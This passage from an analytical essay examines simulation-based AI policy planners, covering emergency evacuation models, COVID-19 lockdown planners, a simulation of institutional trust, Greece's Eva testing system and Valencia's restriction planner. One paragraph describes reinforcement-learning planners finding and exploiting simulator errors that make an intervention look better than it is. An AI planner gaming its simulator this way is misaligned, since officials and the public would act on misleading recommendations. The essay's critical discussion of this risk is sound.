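Suppose that in model A people search for their families during a bomb threat, while in model B they run for the nearest exit. Both models predict that a normal ceremony takes 20 minutes to clear. If $D$ is the observation that it did, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

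Both models predict $D$ equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1. Watching the ceremony doesn't show which model is right about a bomb threat.

The observation is still useful for the parts of the simulation that matter both on a normal day and in an emergency, such as aisle width. The case for the north-west exit depends partly on these, because the exit is near a place where crowds also form on a normal day. Claims about how frightened people react to an announcement have much less support. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed no real emergency and did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

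A learned policy would make the problem worse. The emergency planners compared a few options that people had proposed, whereas RL searches a vast number of strategies for the one that scores best. If the untested part of a simulator contains an error that makes some intervention look better than it is, training is likely to find and exploit it.

Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, propose a way to test AI planners before anyone uses them. They first trained a reinforcement-learning system on COVID-19 records from 186 countries. By their measure, it accumulated a reward of about 12.5 per cent over 100 weeks, compared with 9.5 per cent for the governments' actual decisions. The second stage used a compartmental simulation rather than an agent-based model.

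This two-stage design gives an official less reassurance than it appears to. The published results for the second stage compare outcomes early and late in training, so they show that the system can learn in the simulation but do not independently test the planner from the first stage. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that a planner may learn features of the simulation that do not exist in the real world. They also write that recommendations must be explainable to gain trust, but the study does not test this because no policymakers took part.

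Li and colleagues expect their approach to work best where a normal situation recurs, officials control the relevant decisions, and they can discuss the outcomes in practical terms. Taxation partly fits, since people file returns every year. A pandemic fits poorly because, although modellers could check an epidemic ABM against seasonal flu, people do not respond to flu as they responded to COVID-19 in March 2020.

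### Should users explore instead of asking for answers?

In *Human-Simulation Interaction*, Chen (2026) argues that better accuracy alone cannot remove policymakers' distrust of simulations built from language models. Because people describe a scenario and receive an answer, they treat the simulation as a crystal ball and judge it by whether the answer is right. For many policy problems, nobody can know that in advance. Chen proposes that users instead vary the assumptions, compare many runs and learn which conditions change the result.

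The argument applies even more strongly to a planner that recommends one lockdown stage each morning. An official who receives only "stage 3" can just accept or reject it. If the official can also re-run the simulation, they may find out what the recommendation depends on.

Chen offers no user data, and the emergency planners' experience supports only part of the case. They did explore, most clearly when one of them proposed the exit behind the stage. But they had first wanted to see that the simulation could accurately reproduce something familiar, an ordinary ceremony.

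Exploring a simulation can also produce false confidence, as Chen acknowledges. Chen suggests that users judge a simulation partly by whether it raises considerations they had missed and whether changing the conditions changes the results, but a badly wrong simulator could pass both tests. Someone who spends an afternoon moving sliders in an epidemic model may learn how the software behaves and mistake that for understanding the epidemic.

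### The public's trust

Explanations seem to have a clearer effect on the public than on police officers. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments in which any form of explanation increased people's trust and related behaviour. It suggests that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. That is encouraging for a government that wants compliance, but it also means that a poor explanation might increase trust as much as a good one.

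Governments have reason to worry about public opinion. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* identifies public resistance as a potential challenge in almost half of the government uses of AI it reviewed, and attributes people's concerns partly to past failures of algorithmic decisions.

Balepur, Pei and Sundaram (2025), in *Do You Trust the Process?*, built a simulation of how such distrust could undermine a learned policy. They study institutional trust, the belief that institutions act as the public expects. An aid organisation uses RL to share out something like solar panels among 15 simulated households over 25 rounds. Each household has a trust level $\tau$ between 0 and 1, which is also its probability of accepting what the organisation offers. After each round, trust changes as follows:

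$$\tau_{\text{new}} = 0.5\,\tau_{\text{old}} + 0.5\,(0.8\,u + 0.2\,f).$$

Here $u$ is the household's benefit so far, and $f$ is how equally the benefits are spread among the household and its neighbours. A household with trust of 0.6, a benefit of 0.3 and fairness of 0.9 would end the round with trust of 0.51.

The researchers drew the starting levels of trust at random and chose the weights themselves. They took the general factors from earlier research, but the simulation used no data from real people.

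These assumptions largely determine how much trust remains. Over many rounds, trust approaches $0.8u + 0.2f$. The published budget allows a total benefit of 1 for all 15 households, or about 0.067 each. Even if the organisation divides all of it equally, average trust settles at no more than about 0.25, so a community that starts at 0.8 loses most of its trust whatever the policy. Giving every household the same negligible amount would still leave trust at about 0.20, because equal shares get the full fairness score however small they are.

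Balepur and colleagues compared a version of the organisation that ignored trust with one that estimated it from which households accepted or refused. The version that estimated trust usually produced fairer outcomes and more trust, but did less well by the organisation's own reward. They also tried a quota that penalised the organisation for serving fewer than half of the households. The quota increased fairness and trust when the organisation put low or moderate weight on saving resources, but reduced both when that weight was highest.

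The study identifies a gap in other simulations. Residents in PandemicSimulator obey restrictions with the same probability whether or not the planner has treated them fairly. If a real planner lost the public's trust, its next lockdown could work less well than the last.

### Has a government used such a policy?

None of the ABM studies described here reports that a government adopted its learned policy, and Salesforce explicitly ruled out adoption of its own. A government may still have adopted one, since governments do not publish every tool they use.

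In the summer of 2020, Greece used an RL system called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported in 2021 that Eva found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have. Eva learned from real test results that arrived within days, so officials could check its performance throughout. They would not be able to check a national lockdown policy as quickly or as often.

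The nearest case involving restrictions on a whole population is in the Valencian region of Spain. A team led by the computer scientist Nuria Oliver won an international XPRIZE competition to forecast COVID-19 cases and recommend restrictions. Valencia IA4COVID's *Qualitative Phase 2 Document* describes the team's methods, which involved neither RL nor an ABM.

| | RL planner in PandemicSimulator | Valencian system |
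|---|---|---|
| Source of predictions | 1,000 simulated people | A model that forecasts case numbers |
| How it finds measures | Trial and error guided by a reward | A table of options and simple selection rules |
| What it recommends | One change of stage at a time | Up to ten plans |
| Who weighs cases against restrictions | The designers, in the reward | The official who picks a plan |

The team considered 12 kinds of restriction, each with several levels, giving 7,776,000 possible combinations. It ran the forecasting model on 54,652 of these and recorded the results in a table. The system then keeps the combinations that no other combination beats on both strictness and cases. A second method ranks the restrictions by their importance divided by their cost and activates them in that order. To plan over time, the system tries the best combinations in successive blocks of at least 14 days.

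In an example for Israel, one plan led to 447,345 predicted cases and another to 342,122. The second had about 24 per cent fewer cases but was roughly five times as strict by the team's cost-weighted measure, a trade-off that an official can see and argue about.

The team also tried evolving neural networks but left them out because the simpler methods produced better plans. This is weak evidence that readable methods are generally as good, because the evolutionary search used only ten networks per generation.

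The forecasting model still limits how far anyone should trust the plans. When the team ran the model, a given combination of restrictions eventually led to the same rate of growth in every country, and they built the table on this pattern. But the pattern may reflect the model more than the countries.

The Valencian government had other reasons to trust the team. According to an interview in *Pandemics, analytics and politics*, published by IAPA, an Australian association for data analysts, Oliver was already working with the region's president when the competition began. The team had also run a large public survey, which the government had used extensively since March 2020. The team could test its case forecasts against Spain's third wave, but could not test its recommended restrictions in the same way. Like the emergency planners, officials would have had to extend their trust in the forecasts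 to the restrictions.

The team's document says the government planned to use the recommendations as a key tool in the following months. Neither the document nor the interview describes a restriction that the government introduced or lifted because of them.
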